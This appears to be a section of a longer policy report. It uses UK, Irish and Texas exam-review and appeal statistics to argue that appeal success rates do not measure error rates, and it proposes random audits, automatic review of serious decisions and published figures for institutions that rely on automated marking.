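School exams provide the largest published record of human review. The figures mostly cover marking by people, so they show how review works on a large scale, not how often marking software is wrong. This table combines Ofqual's *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* with the Welsh regulator's release of the same name, both for summer 2025. Ofqual plans to publish its 2026 figures on 10 December.

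| Summer 2025 | Grades awarded | Challenged | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, GCSE | 5,661,970 | 4.3% | 1.0% |
| England, AS and A level | 864,810 | 6.8% | 1.6% |
| Wales, GCSE | 312,880 | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| Wales, AS and A level | 72,775 | 2.2% | 0.3% |

In England, about 24% of the challenged grades changed. Students take several subjects, so the share of students affected is higher than the share of all grades affected. Of the students with GCSE results, 17% had at least one grade challenged and 5.2% had at least one changed.

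The number of grades corrected depends on how many grades schools challenge as well as on how accurate the marking is. GCSE grades were corrected a third as often in Wales as in England, but English schools also challenged three times as many grades, and roughly similar shares of those challenges succeeded. The Welsh figures would look much the same if examiners in both countries made mistakes equally often and Welsh schools challenged fewer grades.

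The English data also show that schools choose carefully which marks to challenge. When a GCSE review changed the mark on a paper, the mark went down about 30% of the time, yet about 58,500 GCSE grades rose and only about 230 fell. This is probably because schools mostly challenge marks just below a grade boundary, where gaining a mark can raise the grade but losing one rarely lowers it. A quarter of the challenged GCSE grades were 3s, one grade below the 4 that students need for many courses and jobs. Students just above a boundary have no reason to ask for a review, even though some of their marks are too high.

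A school that disagrees with the outcome of a review can appeal. *Appeals for GCSE, AS, A level and Project qualifications* (2026), another Ofqual release, covers these appeals, which are far fewer than reviews, and appeals about malpractice findings and special arrangements. In 2024–25, exam boards received 1,930 appeals over GCSEs, AS and A-levels and upheld 1,095 of them, or 56.6%. Those appeals concerned 2,170 grades, of which 720 changed.

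Schools appeal only a tiny fraction of reviews, so that 56.6% does not mean that most reviews are wrong. It does show that a first human review can miss errors that a second person finds. Schools cited a marking error in the review in three-quarters of the GCSE cases and almost four-fifths of the A-level cases. Of the GCSE appeals that boards upheld, the most common gain was one mark, but nearly 18% gained ten marks or more, mostly because the board had overturned or reduced a malpractice penalty. There were only about 55 hearings, the last step within the exam boards, and fewer than ten changed a grade.

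### Why the upheld rate is not the error rate

The upheld rate is the share of decided appeals that succeed. It was 6% in Scotland in 2025 and about 24% for challenged grades in England. In Ireland it was 19% of 26,454 grade appeals in 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Leaving Cert appeals* (2026). These rates are not a sound basis for ranking the three countries' examiners, because they also depend on who appeals and what the rules let a reviewer change.

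The Herald (2023) reported that the success rate for Scottish appeals fell from 29.8% in 2022 to about one in ten in 2023, when SQA stopped considering coursework and practice exams. The rate was 7.6% in 2024. The biggest drop came with the rule change, though marking may also have improved over that time.

The 98.9% of England's grades that did not change were all correct only if none of the unchallenged grades contained a mistake. Dennis Sherwood, who has written a book on unreliable exam grades, points out in *What Ofqual’s new exam data reveals about grading errors* (2025) that a reader who sees that 1.1% of grades changed might assume the rest were correct.

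A month later, Sherwood (2026) went further in *How many exam grades include marking errors?*, suggesting that the share of challenged grades with at least one marking error might apply to all grades. That share was between 24% and 66% in summer 2025, given that reviewers found errors in 38.8% of the papers they looked at. Sherwood argues that examiners do not know who can afford a review or where the grade boundaries will fall, so neither can affect how many errors they make. He accepts that schools can look at marked papers before asking for a review, but thinks this matters little, because 61.2% of the reviewed papers had no errors.

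The last step does not follow, because Ofqual's figures are consistent with very different error rates. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 papers contain a marking error, and that teachers who look at the papers request reviews of 12% of those with errors and 2% of the rest. Reviewers would receive 12 papers with errors and 18 without, so they would review 3% of all papers and find errors in 40% of those. Both percentages are very close to what happened in England, but the true error rate in this example is 10%. If teachers could not spot errors at all, the same results would imply a true rate of about 40%.

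His point about grade boundaries has a similar weakness. Examiners do not know where the boundary will be, but students who end up just below the grade they expected are more likely than others to have had a harsh examiner.

Sherwood invites correction, and he is right that the unchallenged grades could hide many mistakes. The Observer's *Nearly 40,000 pupils forced to resit GCSE English* reports research suggesting that these pupils had to retake the exam because of who marked their paper. If that is right, the number of pupils affected in this one subject is about two-thirds of the number of GCSE grades raised on review across all subjects in summer 2025.

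### Checking a random sample

Sherwood's remedy is to study a representative sample. An institution can pick decisions at random from those nobody appealed and have reviewers re-examine them blind. It should also sample the appeals it rejected, because otherwise it cannot tell how many errors its reviewers miss.

Suppose a university uses software to mark 10,000 essays. Of the 300 students who appeal, 90 win. The university then re-marks 70 of the 210 essays by students who lost their appeals and 400 of the 9,700 by students who did not appeal, and counts the marks that were clearly too low.

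| Students | Number | Wrong marks found | Estimated wrong marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appealed and won | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Appealed and lost | 210 | 7 in a sample of 70 | 21 |
| Did not appeal | 9,700 | 12 in a sample of 400 | 291 |
| All | 10,000 | | 402 |

The university can now estimate every term in the formula. About 4% of students received a mark that was too low (*e*). Of those 402 students, 111 appealed, so *a* is 28%, and 90 of the 111 won, so *c* is 81%. About 312 students, or 3.1%, still have a mark that is too low. Without the samples, the university would have known only that it upheld 30% of appeals and changed 0.9% of marks, and neither figure is close to the 4% of students who were marked too low.

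The 470 re-marks would cost about £4,200 at the rates assumed earlier for blind re-marking. The estimate of how many students were wronged but did not appeal is still rough, because finding 12 errors in 400 essays is consistent with anything from about 170 to 500 such students.

Comparing groups costs much more. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference between a 4% and a 6% error rate, the university would need to sample about 1,900 essays from each group, at roughly £17,000 per group. It could spread the work over several years, if the software stayed the same, or sample small groups more heavily than large ones.

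Random checks work less well for accusations of cheating. An essay contains most of what a marker needs, but the file of a student who accepted a penalty without contesting it may contain little besides the detector's report. An auditor can still look for obvious errors and check whether the panel had any other evidence. The university could also invite the sampled students to send drafts, but some will have deleted them and others will not want to reopen the matter.

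### Automatic review of serious decisions

An audit measures errors but corrects only those in the sample. For decisions with severe consequences, such as an expulsion, a failed degree or a refused school place, an institution could review every case without waiting for an appeal, which would raise *a* in the formula to 100%.

Automatic review would leave 0.8% of group A and 1.8% of group B with wrong decisions, compared with 2.4% and 5.4% when students have to appeal. The gap between the groups would shrink from three percentage points to one, but the ratio would stay at about 2.2 because reviewers would still miss more of group B's errors. An institution that tracked only the ratio would see no improvement in equality, even though automatic review had spared 357 students in group B a wrong result.

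Those figures assume that reviewers are as accurate in automatic reviews as they are in appeals, which is probably optimistic. An appellant tells the reviewer where to look and brings evidence the institution does not have. A reviewer working through hundreds of decisions, most of them correct, may also start to approve them by habit. The institution should therefore let students add evidence before an automatic review and still appeal afterwards.

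The cost depends on how many decisions count as serious. If 500 of the 10,000 essays failed, re-marking only those would cost £4,500 on the same assumptions. If 50 of those fails were wrong and reviewers caught 40 of them, each correction would cost about £110. Few universities could argue that this is too much to prevent a wrongful fail.

Misconduct cases are more expensive. Reviewing 200 penalties at three and a half hours each would cost £21,000, but only £3,150 if 15% of the students appealed. Most of that saving would come from students not asking for a review. A university could reasonably review every suspension and expulsion automatically and leave students to appeal against warnings, as long as a warning cannot later turn a second accusation into an expulsion.

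### What institutions should publish

SQA's summary is a good model for appeals, although it has no audit results. Besides the number of appeals and the waiting times on the White House's list, a school, university or exam board that relies on automated decisions should publish these figures at least once a year:

- how many decisions of each kind it made, and in how many of them software decided alone
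- how many appeals students withdrew, and how many it refused to consider
- the upheld rate for each kind of decision, with the size and direction of the changes
- the error rates from random samples of unappealed decisions and rejected appeals, with their margins of error
- appeal rates, upheld rates and, where the samples are large enough, error rates by income, sex, disability, first language and type of school

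It should also split the results by whether software or a person made the original decision. In Texas, computers had set 58% of the reading scores that rose on rescoring in spring 2026, but they had also set most of the original scores. To compare computers with human scorers, a reader would need to know how many of the scores that districts challenged came from each.

Small numbers can identify people, so SQA rounds its figures to the nearest five and withholds counts below five. A college with a dozen appeals a year could publish little by group under that rule, so it should combine several years' results.
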